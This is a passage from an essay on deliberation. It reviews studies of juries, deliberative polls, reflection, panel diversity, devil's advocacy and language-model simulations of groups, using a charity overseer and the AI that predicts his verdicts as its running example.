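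Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were gathering information than during formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer infer that internal reflection may matter far more than advocates of democratic discussion have assumed. This fits Goodin's earlier argument that much of deliberation happens inside people's heads.

During the information phase, though, the jurors visited the road together and heard one another question the witnesses, so the phase wasn't solitary. They also learned a great deal in a short time, so their attitudes may have changed because of the new facts rather than time to reflect on them.

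Some of the information phase's apparent advantage may also come from its position, since the jury received its information first. Suppose a juror's opinion would end up 30 points from where it began once she had heard everything, and each phase moves her half of the remaining distance. She would move 15 points in the first phase and 7.5 in the second, whether information or discussion came first. To rule out this effect, Goodin and Niemeyer would have needed other juries that talked before hearing the witnesses.

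The twelve jurors also spent four days together, so their results are closer to one observation than to twelve. If a single witness impressed them all, the information phase would seem to have a large effect, and another jury with a duller witness might show the opposite. The result is a good reason to doubt that discussion causes all of the change in jurors' views, but it doesn't show how much of that change Hugh could reach by reflecting alone. It also conflicts with Fishkin and colleagues' claim that people who received only information in earlier deliberative polls barely changed their minds.

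### Changing the order of topics in New Haven

Fishkin had already helped run an experiment that dealt with the problem of order. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues report on a deliberative poll held in March 2002 with 133 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns. Its two topics were the future of the local airport and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses.

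Everyone received a briefing on both topics at home. On Saturday morning, half of the small groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport and questioned experts about it, while the other half did the same for the tax. At midday, all participants answered questions on both topics, and in the afternoon the groups swapped topics. By midday, the airport groups had received the invitation and the tax briefing and had met their fellow participants, but they hadn't yet discussed the tax, so they serve as a comparison group for those who had.

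The table gives the average opinion on the tax. A score of 1 means strong support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing and strong opposition to leaving each town in control of its own revenue, and −1 means the reverse.

| Groups | Before the weekend | Saturday midday | End of the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed the tax first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Discussed the airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

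Opinion moved by about 0.3, or about 16 points on a 100-point scale, in the groups that discussed the tax that morning. It hardly moved in the other groups until they discussed it too, and then it also moved by about 0.3.

The airport results were different. Support for expanding the service over ending it fell by 0.17 among people who had discussed the airport and by 0.09 among those who hadn't. A gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Neither group's views changed much afterwards. Most of the change seems to have happened before the formal discussion, while people were reading the briefing or talking to family and colleagues about the coming weekend.

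Farrar and colleagues suggest that discussion matters less on topics people already know. In the preceding year, the main local newspaper had published 74 articles about the airport and seven that mentioned tax sharing. Two topics are too few to establish this explanation, because the airport and tax sharing also differ in other ways. If it is right, Hugh would learn more from a meeting about the programme abroad than from one about the clinic, which the town has presumably been arguing over for years.

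People who discussed the airport first had only the briefing to go on for tax sharing, and their views on it didn't change. This counts against solitary reflection like Hugh's afternoon with the folder only if they read the briefing closely, and they may not have. They answered 27 per cent of the factual questions about tax sharing correctly before the weekend and 34 per cent by Saturday midday. Among those who had spent the morning on tax sharing, the figure rose from 24 to 64 per cent.

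The morning's discussion also included a session with experts, so the experiment doesn't show how much people gained from one another. Farrar and colleagues say it is not yet known how much the changes depend on reading or listening, and on solitary or social processes.

The New Haven experiment does strengthen List and colleagues' earlier finding that deliberative polls bring people's rankings closer to a single line. They had only compared the same people before and after a whole event. In New Haven, the share of people whose rankings of the tax options fitted one line rose from 47 to 78 per cent among those who discussed the tax that morning, and from 56 to 63 per cent among those who had not yet discussed it. The second group's share reached 84 per cent after they discussed it too.

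### Seven minutes of reflection before a group chat

In a study of 1,173 people in the United States, Li and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, set aside time for participants to think alone, which neither the jury nor the New Haven poll did. Each participant read a short neutral summary of one policy and rated it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work, study or volunteer to keep their public health insurance, and letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

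The participants then spent seven minutes on one of three randomly assigned tasks. Some watched an unrelated video. Others wrote down their view and their main reason for it, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might argue. The rest discussed the same questions with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and not to persuade anyone. Everyone rated the policy again, joined an anonymous ten-minute text chat with two other people from the same condition, and gave a final rating. The 391 groups each included both a supporter and an opponent where possible.

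Before the chat, the people who had reflected in writing held more extreme opinions than those who had watched the video. The average difference was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 3 that measures distance from neutral, equivalent to about one person in eight moving one point further from neutral. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.14. Li and colleagues connect this result with the argumentative theory of reasoning.

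The evidence for this effect is weak. It comes from one of 18 exploratory comparisons made at that stage, without any correction for their number. About one of the 18 would pass the usual significance test by chance if reflection had no effect. Six did pass, so they probably aren't all due to chance, but this one had the highest p-value of the six (0.041). It's also unclear whether the chatbot prevented the problem, because the people who used it were not significantly less extreme than those who wrote alone. After the group chat, people in all three conditions were equally extreme.

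Writing alone also made people less sure that they understood how the policy would work, by 0.3 points out of 7. The drop came from the 42 per cent who admitted in writing that they lacked some relevant knowledge. Only 22 per cent of those using the chatbot did so, perhaps because it didn't always ask. An overseer who reflected alone in writing might therefore end up with a stronger opinion and a better sense of how little he knows, though the averages don't show whether the same people experienced both changes.

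The next table shows how far opinions moved, in points on the 7-point scale.

| | Video | Writing alone | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average movement before the group chat | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Share of people who moved before the chat | 17.4 per cent | 23.0 per cent | 30.1 per cent |
| Average distance between first and last rating | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Fall during the chat in the gap between a group's furthest-apart members | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

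The people who watched the video moved by 0.24 points on average, even though it told them nothing about the policy, presumably because few people answer a question exactly the same way twice. Seven minutes of writing added only 0.06 points to that. The ten-minute chat had a much larger effect, since the people who had watched the video moved by 0.70 points during it.

The Queensland jurors, by contrast, changed their views more before the formal discussion, but they were learning new facts in that phase. Li and colleagues had everyone read the summary before giving a first rating, so those who wrote alone had only what they already knew to work with. The chat then gave them two other people's arguments. In New Haven, too, the people who changed their minds about the tax were those who had just learned most about it. The three studies are compatible if people mainly change their minds when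 they encounter something new, whether in a document or from another person, though none of them tested this directly.

People who used the chatbot changed their ratings earlier, and then changed them less during the group chat (0.55 points) than people who had watched the video. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's questions made people imagine part of the discussion in advance, as Goodin proposed. On average, ratings also changed in the same direction in all three conditions, so the chatbot probably wasn't steering people towards its own view. But the chatbot users' changes before and during the group chat add up to 0.97 points, while their first and last ratings were only 0.73 points apart, so some of them must have moved one way with the chatbot and back with the group.

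The chatbot also gave people more than time to think, because its instructions allowed it to raise an opposing consideration directly. It told one opponent of facial recognition that a supporter might see the technology as a necessary trade-off for public safety, and asked how that supporter would answer her concern about privacy. People who used the chatbot were also more likely to look up outside information. Hugh could get similar help from a friend who asked good questions, so these results don't show what he could achieve entirely alone.

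### Better discussions and better verdicts

The experiment mainly tested whether reflection improves the discussion that follows. Li and colleagues measured the quality of discussion with the Discourse Quality Index, which gives a message more points if it connects a demand to a reason, treats counterarguments with respect and looks for common ground, among other things. Groups whose members had used the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31) and groups that had written alone (*d* = 0.27). About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the typical video group. Writing alone made no detectable difference.

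The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start (*d* = 0.38). Li and colleagues found no benefit in the 88 groups whose members began on the same side, but those groups were too few to rule out a benefit of the same size.

The language model that ran the chatbot also gave the scores, so its scores might be too high for the kind of balanced sentence that the chatbot encourages people to write. A different model's scores for the groups correlated closely with the first model's (0.88), though both models may share this bias. People who scored a sample of 108 messages agreed with the first model's scores fairly well overall (0.70), and particularly on how well the speaker justified a demand, but hardly at all on respect for the groups affected by a policy (0.05).

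Even a perfect score on this index wouldn't show that a group had reached a better conclusion. Li and colleagues describe two people who both opposed facial recognition as strongly as the scale allowed, before and after the experiment. The one who had written alone told her group about police officers stalking their wives, and her contribution scored 3.80. The one who had used the chatbot granted that the technology could help to catch criminals and find missing people, but objected to the lack of consent. That contribution scored 7.40. The second contribution is more useful to a colleague who wants to understand the dispute, but both people would give Arthur the same rating.

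The narrowing of opinions within groups is similarly ambiguous. The gap between members fell in every condition, and fell most after the chatbot. People might have moved closer because they understood one another's reasons, or because they preferred to agree. The chats were anonymous and each person gave the final rating separately, so embarrassment probably played a smaller part than in Asch's experiments. Li and colleagues did not collect ratings a month later, which would have shown whether the agreement lasted.

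Discussion didn't always make people more moderate. In groups whose members began on the same side, opinions moved 0.32 points further from neutral during the chat, compared with 0.04 points in mixed groups. The shift in like-minded groups was more than twice the 0.13 points associated with writing alone. Li and colleagues didn't assign people to like-minded groups at random, so the topic might explain part of this. Most of these groups discussed public broadcasting, on which opinion in the sample was lopsided. Still, the comparison suggests that an overseer who wants to avoid becoming more extreme should worry more about talking only to people who agree with him than about thinking alone.

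### An experiment that would settle the question for an overseer

Everyone in the experiment by Li and colleagues eventually joined a group, so it did not test longer reflection alone. After seven minutes, the people who wrote alone were 0.13 points more extreme than those who had watched the video. With an afternoon to themselves, the writers might have become more extreme still, or they might have thought of the objections that their groups later raised.

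An experiment for Hugh would therefore keep some people alone throughout. Ueshima and colleagues did this in their study of sharing, and found that people who reflected alone showed none of the shift that appeared in the pairs. But each member of a pair heard a partner's reasons, while the people on their own heard no one else's. Researchers could correct for this with the test already suggested for polarization, giving some of the people working alone a meeting transcript with the names removed, and the others only the original folder. If the transcript readers ended up with the same ratings as the people at the meetings, Hugh could read the minutes instead of attending.

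The sessions should last at least an afternoon, because Christiano has in mind hours or a week of reflection, and seven minutes may be enough time for people to remember their reasons but not to question them. The experiment would also need about 800 people in each of two conditions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as *d* = 0.14 between them. Li and colleagues had about 400 in each.

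Such an experiment would still only show how people respond on average, and Arthur has to predict how Hugh would respond. The charity could run a smaller trial on Hugh. He would rate each of 40 proposals, then a coin toss would decide whether he reflected on it alone or consulted the economist and the nurse before rating it again. If his ratings typically change by about 10 points up or down, a trial with 20 proposals per procedure would probably detect an average difference of about 9 points between the two. It would miss smaller differences, as well as effects that raised some ratings and lowered others by the same amount.

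Hugh couldn't tell from a difference in ratings alone which procedure to prefer, so the experiment needs a standard. One candidate is the full-consideration attitude described by Luskin and colleagues. Researchers can't give people the unlimited information and reflection it requires, but they could bring them back months later, give them all the documents and transcripts and a full week, and ask for another rating. The better procedure would be the one whose earlier ratings were closer to these later ones.

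However, people must spend that week either alone or with others, and choosing one for everybody would favour the matching procedure. Assigning the final week at random as well avoids this. Suppose people who first reflected alone gave the move abroad an average of 40, and people who consulted others gave it 55. If everyone is near 55 after the final week, however they spent it, consultation got people there sooner and Hugh should consult. If those who spend the week alone finish at 40 and those who spend it with others finish at 55, each procedure reliably leads to its own answer, and Hugh can't learn from more ratings which one is his considered judgment. He would have to choose on other grounds, such as which verdict he recognises as his own or which one the patients could accept.

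## Who the other participants should be

In the proposed trial, Hugh consults an aid economist and a nurse from the clinic. If he consulted two old friends or two patients instead, he would hear different facts and feel different pressures, and the trial might have a different result. The charity can choose from six kinds of participants: copies of Hugh, friends or colleagues he picks, subject experts, a random sample of the public, people the decision affects, and convinced opponents of whatever he is inclined to do. The table roughly compares them on the four tests of an authoritative verdict.

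| | Accuracy | Ownership | Irrelevant influences | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Hugh | Add little evidence, but can divide the work | Strong | Cancel a bad day, keep his habits | Weak |
| Friends he picks | Add some facts, share many blind spots | Strong, since they know his values | He wants to please them | Weak |
| Experts | Strong on facts in their field | Weaker if he simply defers | Wording and order still sway them | Depends on who trusts them |
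| Random sample | Wide experience, little special knowledge | Weak | Individual quirks cancel, a slanted briefing doesn't | Strong with the public |
| People affected | Know things nobody else does | Depends on how far he cares about their wishes | Pity, and their own interests | Strong with those who attend |
| Convinced opponents | Look hardest for flaws | Safe if he rules alone | Anger may harden him | The losing side gets a hearing |

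Copies and friends both protect ownership, but eleven near-copies of Hugh amount to barely more than one judge. If flattery from the clinic's director has swayed him, the copies are swayed too. A friend of thirty years might notice, but she might also keep quiet to spare his feelings, and Hugh probably chose her as a friend partly because they see things the same way.

### Experts on right and wrong

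An aid economist knows more than Hugh about foreign programmes. It is less clear who knows more than he does about what the charity owes the town. Moral philosophers are the obvious candidates. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether training protects philosophers' judgments from irrelevant influences. They gave moral puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields.

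In one puzzle, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one in four chance of saving everybody. Of the philosophers who read how many people would be saved, 32 per cent chose the gamble, compared with 79 per cent of those who read how many would die. Among the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent. Hugh has to make a very similar comparison, between a certain 200 patients and a gamble on a larger number, so Arthur could influence an expert panel just by how it words the options.

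The order of the cases also affected judgments. People who began with a trolley dilemma involving a runaway boxcar rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Those who had just read about pushing or dropping somebody into its path rated diverting it 4.2, slightly on the bad side of neutral. Philosophers were no less affected than other participants, nor were ethics specialists or people who claimed expertise on these puzzles. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reports that later work confirmed the findings.

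Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others (typically 98 seconds over the first boxcar case instead of 49), but wording and order influenced them just as much. That is still far less time than Hugh's afternoon, and the participants didn't discuss the cases with each other. The wording may also be partly relevant, since some people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because experts should know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

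Philosophers could still give Hugh distinctions and arguments he hadn't thought of, but the charity shouldn't treat their verdicts as less affected by wording than other people's. Giving every panel member both wordings wouldn't solve the problem, because in the experiment the wording people saw first affected their answer to the next case. Giving half the panel one wording first and half the other would at least let the two effects cancel in the average.

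### Whether variety beats ability

If the best-qualified people make the same mistakes, a more varied panel might do better. Lu Hong and Scott Page, who are usually cited for this, reported in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that in their computer model, randomly selected teams beat teams of the best individual performers.

The "problem solvers" are simple search procedures that look for the highest value among 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value. Each procedure has an ordered set of three different step sizes between 1 and 20. It checks the point that is its first step size ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with the second, and so on until none of the three finds an improvement. In a team, one procedure continues from where another stopped. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840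 possible procedures, and a team of ten drawn at random did better than a team of the ten that do best alone.

Thompson (2014) reproduced this result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* and listed the two teams from one run. The ten best procedures use only ten different step sizes between them, while the ten random ones use 19 of the 20. A team gets stuck only where none of its step sizes leads upwards, so the random team gets stuck in fewer places, which may explain the result.

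Thompson, a mathematician, doesn't think diversity explains the result. Hong and Page scored the diversity of two procedures by counting the positions in which their lists differ. When she built teams with the highest possible score, they did worse than the typical random team. She concludes that the model illustrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. A defender of diversity can reply that the score measures the wrong thing. It treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both use the same three step sizes. A team could therefore get a perfect score with only ten step sizes in total.

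Her criticism of the theorem that accompanies the model is harder to answer. Suppose there are six kinds of problem solver, each of which sometimes gets stuck, and that wherever one gets stuck another can make progress. Fifty solvers drawn at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, so together they always find the best solution. But if 10,000 are drawn and only the best fifty are kept, those fifty will almost certainly all be of the single best kind, and they will get stuck wherever it does. The theorem therefore compares a team that contains every kind of solver with a team that contains only one. Thompson calls the theorem trivial once its errors are corrected, and points out that no employer chooses between such teams.

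Hugh might, since one of his options really is a panel of clones. But the theorem assumes that extra copies add nothing, so it doesn't apply if the copies divide the work, as they do in Christiano's HCH.

In *Making the Difference*, Page defends the broader idea that people with different tools can achieve more by combining them than by using them separately. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle when variety is worth a loss of skill. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't be used to establish whether or when it does. There is little evidence from people. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which the prediction that diversity beats ability held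 when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but failed when the same participants tried an abstract statistical problem. Perhaps some people guess too many marbles and others too few, whereas people who don't know the statistics all make the same mistake.

The model has two further limits that matter for the charity. First, it assumes that everyone agrees on how good each solution is. A varied panel might well find a cheaper way to run the clinic, but its members may disagree about whether loyalty to the town is worth treating fewer patients, and new ways of searching for solutions won't settle that. Second, diversity in the model means differences in how people approach a problem. The University of Michigan's announcement of the result, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, distinguishes these from differences of race, gender, age or life experience.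 A random sample of the public may represent citizens fairly without being good at spotting a fraudulent partner. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people draw unjustified conclusions when they conflate such reasons for diversity.

### Like-minded and mixed groups in Finland

Differences of opinion are easier to study than differences of approach. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, surveyed a random sample of adults around Turku about immigration, excluded those with middling views, and invited supporters and opponents of immigration to a day of discussion. They randomly assigned the 207 who came to like-minded or mixed groups of about eight. Every group had a moderator and the same briefing, and participants were asked to be respectful and give reasons for their views. A control group only filled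 in questionnaires. The study scored attitudes from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour).

| Starting view and group | Before | After | Change | Change in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against, like-minded group | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| Against, mixed group | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +0.50 |
| In favour, like-minded group | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | −0.51 |
| In favour, mixed group | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | −0.51 |

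In the study published as *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?* (2015), opponents of immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only to one another. The paper concludes that rules of good discussion can reduce the harm done when people deliberate only with those who agree with them.

This is less impressive given the last column, where opponents who stayed at home moved almost as far, by 0.50 points. Both halves of the control group drifted towards the middle, as people selected for strong opinions usually do when they answer a second time. Allowing for that drift, opponents in like-minded groups hardly moved, while supporters in such groups moved 0.80 points further from the middle, which looks like ordinary group polarization on a small scale. Opponents in mixed groups moved 1.30 points more than the controls. These differences are rough, since attendees and non-attendees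 started with slightly different views, but they suggest that the moderator and the rules weren't a substitute for members who disagreed.

Better knowledge of the facts doesn't explain the mixed groups' effect, because like-minded groups learned just as much. On average, participants answered 43 per cent of the questions about immigration correctly before the event and 63 per cent afterwards. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, found that participants who moderated their views and those who polarized had similar social, cognitive and emotional profiles, so an organiser couldn't easily have predicted whose views would become more moderate.

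Convinced opponents can be hard to recruit. The organisers invited 183 supporters and 183 opponents of immigration, and 121 supporters came but only 86 opponents. The opponents who stayed away held more hostile views than those who came. In mixed groups, people who felt that others interrupted or dominated moved less towards tolerance. Meeting first with like-minded people may help, since Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund note in *Talking with like-minded people* that people who find political disagreement difficult may find it easier to take part among their peers. The clinic's patients could first meet by themselves and work out what they want to tell Hugh.

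### What changes before anyone speaks

Opponents of immigration who happened to have an immigrant in their group moved about 0.8 points further towards tolerance than other participants, though there were only 28 such people. This may be because the immigrant told them something they hadn't known about immigrants' lives, or because they felt awkward about opposing immigration in front of an immigrant.

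An experiment with mock juries in Michigan separates these a little. Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, showed 29 six-person juries a video summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault. Fourteen juries were all White, and 15 had four White members and two Black members. Jurors could see who was in their group from the start. In private verdicts recorded before they discussed the case, 50.5 per cent of White jurors in all-White groups voted guilty, compared with 33.8 per cent of White jurors in mixed groups.

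The mixed juries then had fuller discussions. They covered an average of 30.5 of the 46 main facts of the case, compared with 25.9 for the all-White juries, and made 4.1 factual errors instead of 7.3. White jurors each raised more facts and made fewer mistakes when they sat in mixed groups, so Black jurors weren't the main source of the difference. White jurors in mixed groups were also more willing to discuss racism. Someone objected to discussing it in all five of the all-White juries where it came up, but in only two of the nine mixed ones.

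We don't know which juries would have reached better verdicts, because only one of the 29 convicted and the video didn't show clearly whether the man was guilty. Sommers suggests that the mixed groups reminded White jurors to guard against prejudice, which would make their early leniency a correction. He admits that these jurors may just have wanted approval. Their greater accuracy fits the first explanation better, since wanting to be liked doesn't obviously help anyone remember forensic evidence, though worrying about looking foolish might.

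The jurors' private votes also show a weakness in a safeguard that worked well in other experiments. Hugh can keep the nurse's opinion from influencing his first rating by writing the rating down before she speaks. But if he already knows she is coming, expecting her may have changed the rating. To find out how the other participants affect his rating, he would have to write down a number before he learns who is on the panel.

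### Opponents who mean it

It would be convenient if the treasurer, who likes the proposed move, could argue against it for an hour. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes her first experiment on this kind of role-play in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All the participants favoured a low sum, but in some groups another member argued for a high one, either as her own opinion or because the experimenter had openly asked her to play devil's advocate. The experimenters had written her messages beforehand, so they were the same in both cases.

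People who had faced the sincere dissenter later listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original view, as if the exercise had helped them convince themselves.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tried more convincing role-play. In one version, everybody knew that the devil's advocate believed what she had been asked to argue, but this still didn't work. Only people who faced a dissenter with no assigned role came up with more and better solutions to a management problem. Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can hope to change the mind of someone playing a part, so the others don't engage with her in the same way.

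The experiments counted thoughts and solutions, and a longer list doesn't guarantee a better decision. They do suggest that the treasurer's hour of dutiful opposition could leave Hugh surer of himself without having tested his view. A copy of Hugh with instructions to disagree would presumably be no better. (Herzog and Hertwig's exercise of arguing against one's own first guess doesn't contradict this, because averaging two estimates can help even if nobody changes their mind.)

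Nemeth holds that dissent makes the majority think more widely even when the dissenter is wrong. Similarly, Asch's participants resisted the majority better when another person gave a wrong answer that differed from the majority's. So Hugh can benefit from hearing a sincere critic whose conclusion he will reject.

### Whom AI developers have asked

Companies that build AI systems have mostly turned to broad samples of the public and to experts. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked around 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample was roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform where users cannot reply directly to one another. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

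The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements and turned the widely supported ones into a "constitution", a list of principles, which Anthropic used to train an experimental model. About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written itself. The organisers left out statements that divided the participants, such as those on whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights. Because this method finds what people already agree on, it would leave out almost everything the charity finds difficult.

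In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey in which more than 1,000 people in various countries ranked possible answers to contentious requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It revised some passages where the two disagreed and put off or rejected other changes. OpenAI thus acted as a consulted overseer, taking advice from the public but making the decisions itself, except that the people it consulted never talked to it or to one another. The forum on AI agents that Meta and five other companies joined that November also included briefing and discussion. Anthropic relied on its own staff for the constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models.

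When a rule mainly affects a small group, a sample that mirrors the public will include few of its members. If a rule about medical advice matters mainly to people with a condition that one person in 500 has, a sample of 1,000 will include about two of them. In the charity's case, a random sample of the country would probably include none of the clinic's 200 patients.

### Two panels for the charity

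Imagine Hugh invites four friends from the town, all of whom drive. They accept Arthur's 40 per cent and assume that if the clinic closes, 150 of its patients will find treatment in the next town. On those figures, the move would treat 400 people on average and leave 50 without care. The friends still dislike the move because they feel the charity belongs to the town. They begin with ratings of 35, 40, 40 and 45, and after an hour together they all say 30 or 35.

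A second panel consists of the aid economist, a patient of the clinic, a patient from abroad who joins by video, a donor drawn by lot, and a critic who has argued for years that charities shouldn't favour their own towns. The economist has seen similar programmes fail and puts the chance of success at 30 per cent. The clinic's patient explains that the bus has stopped running, so only 50 of the 200 could reach the next town. The move would now treat 300 people on average and leave 150 without care, so the expected gain falls from 350 people to 150. The patient from abroad describes having no clinic at all. The economist gives a rating of 45, the clinic's patient 15, the patient from abroad 90, the donor 50 and the critic 65.

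The friends got both of their figures wrong and never found out, although their agreement makes them sound more convincing. Both mistakes happened to favor the proposal they were rejecting, so better information would have strengthened their case, but they would have missed mistakes in the other direction just as easily. Their one advantage over the second panel is that they know how much Hugh's promise to the clinic's founder means to him.

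The second panel's median is 50, so if the clinic is rated 48, the money goes abroad. If a second patient of the clinic, who also says 15, replaces the patient from abroad, the median falls to 45 and the money stays, so the outcome depends on who fills that one seat. If Hugh consults the panel and then rules alone, with the same substitution he loses one person's account of life without a clinic. That is a real loss, but it doesn't by itself move his rating by any fixed amount. People with a stake in the outcome, and opponents with a fixed position, are therefore safer as advisers than as voters.

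### Who picks the panel

Consulting others may not correct Hugh's errors if he chooses whom to consult. Suppose the programme's true chance of success is 30 per cent, and the estimates of everyone he might ask are spread evenly between 0 and 60. Hugh believes the chance is 40 per cent, and considers people sensible if their estimates are within 10 points of his. If he consults only those people, their estimates will range from 30 to 50 and average 40, whereas the average across everyone would be 30. He will conclude that sensible people have confirmed his view.

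If the chairman picks the panel, his biases replace Hugh's. Hugh also has less ownership of the judgment, because the chairman controls which considerations reach him, even if Hugh writes down the final number. If a neutral person picks the panel instead, someone still has to appoint that person. Carlsmith found the same regress in choosing a reflection procedure.

The charity can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Hugh could decide what kinds of people will sit on the panel before he knows which proposal will come up, so that he can't design the panel around a conclusion. The arrangement would still be his in a general way, since he chose it when he had nothing to gain. The clinic's patients and the critics could choose their own spokespeople, since Hugh might otherwise pick a critic who is easy to answer. Similarly, in commercial arbitration each side often names one arbitrator, and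 those two choose a third. A lottery could fill the remaining seats. Hugh could also sometimes consult two panels in random order, one chosen by him and one by the chairman, and see whether his ratings differ.

A lottery needs a list of names, though, and somebody has to decide who goes on it. The charity has addresses for its donors and the clinic's patients, but it has no list of the 1,000 people abroad, who won't become patients unless Hugh approves the move.

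## Whether an AI can predict or assist a group's verdict

The charity can't invite everyone its decision affects, and the people it can invite won't meet every time Arthur has to act, so Arthur would usually have to predict what a panel would conclude, just as it predicts what Hugh would conclude. This requires predicting both each member's starting view and how discussion would change those views, and an AI could be good at one and bad at the other.

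### Whether five people are harder to predict than one

A pooled verdict can be easier to predict than Hugh's own. Suppose Arthur's prediction of any one person's rating is typically 10 points out. If its errors about the five trustees are independent, its prediction of their average rating is typically 4.5 points out, because the errors partly cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, they cancel less, and the prediction is typically 7.7 points out.

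Discussion can remove this advantage. In the earlier example of DeGroot's model, Arthur could know all three starting ratings and still predict 60 instead of 68 because it doesn't know how stubborn the chairman is. Real meetings may be even harder to predict, since discussion made the mock juries' awards less predictable than their members' private awards.

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a simulated member of a group by whether the group would, on average, reach an equally good outcome for its members if the stand-in replaced the person. By this standard, Arthur doesn't need to reproduce everything a trustee would say, because much of the trustee's phrasing has no effect on the outcome. But getting each remark nearly right isn't enough, because every small error changes how the others reply,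 and the errors build up. A lifelike transcript would still fail the standard if the panel ended at the wrong number.

### Predicting where people start

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to play 640 fictional Koreans, each with a detailed biography, and to choose between two positions on eight policy questions. For a typical demographic group, the simulated share choosing a position differed from the share in national surveys by 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group favouring a position more than another did, the simulated groups differed in the same direction 49 times and in the opposite direction 51 times.

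The simulated citizens were also too alike. On the original questionnaires, two of them with the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of answers nearly half the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people. Five other models, including GPT-6-luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, were no more reliable at predicting which groups favoured what. Jang and colleagues ran all six models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so they might do better with it on.

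Arthur would know much more about Hugh's trustees than their age and region, so these results apply better to the random sample of the public or the patients abroad, whom Arthur has never met.

### Human elections and simulated ones

*To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) compared human groups with simulated copies of the same groups. In the human groups, 748 people discussed Lost at Sea, a survival exercise, in groups of four. Each member then said how willing they were to lead, and the group elected one of the two most willing. The leader's score on the exercise determined everyone's reward. In 88 groups, members chose names, pronouns and avatars. In the other 99, they appeared as gender-neutral animals such as "Bear".

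Men and other participants did equally well at the exercise, but in the groups with visible identities, 65 per cent of the elected leaders were men. Leaders in those groups scored, on average, 14.5 per cent lower than their group's best member. In the groups whose members appeared as animals, 55 per cent of the leaders were men, a share that chance could easily explain.

Qian and colleagues then gave language models each participant's demographic details and survey answers, showed them the real group's conversation, and had them nominate themselves and vote. They mainly compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 3.5, the companies' small models in April 2025. When identities were visible, the Gemini groups elected the same person as the human group 46 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, and fell short of the best choice by about as much as the human groups did.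 GPT also did better than chance. When members appeared as animals, Gemini and GPT matched the human choice reliably only if the humans had elected a man, and without demographic details they no longer matched it at all.

When identities were visible, the Claude groups rarely agreed with the human ones but chose leaders only about 2 per cent worse than the best available. Qian and colleagues suggest that Claude was compensating for human bias. Another possible explanation is that the simulated voters had far less opportunity to choose badly, because a man and someone who wasn't a man tied for the best score in 93 per cent of their groups, compared with 36 per cent of the human groups.

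At a match rate of 46 per cent, Arthur would name the wrong leader more often than the right one, even after reading what everybody had said. All these models are now out of date, and Qian and colleagues expected larger ones to match people better. But Arthur would have no transcript to read if the group never met. Qian and colleagues gave the models human transcripts partly because, in trials, conversations written by the models had gone in directions that human ones never did.

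### Predicting what talking does

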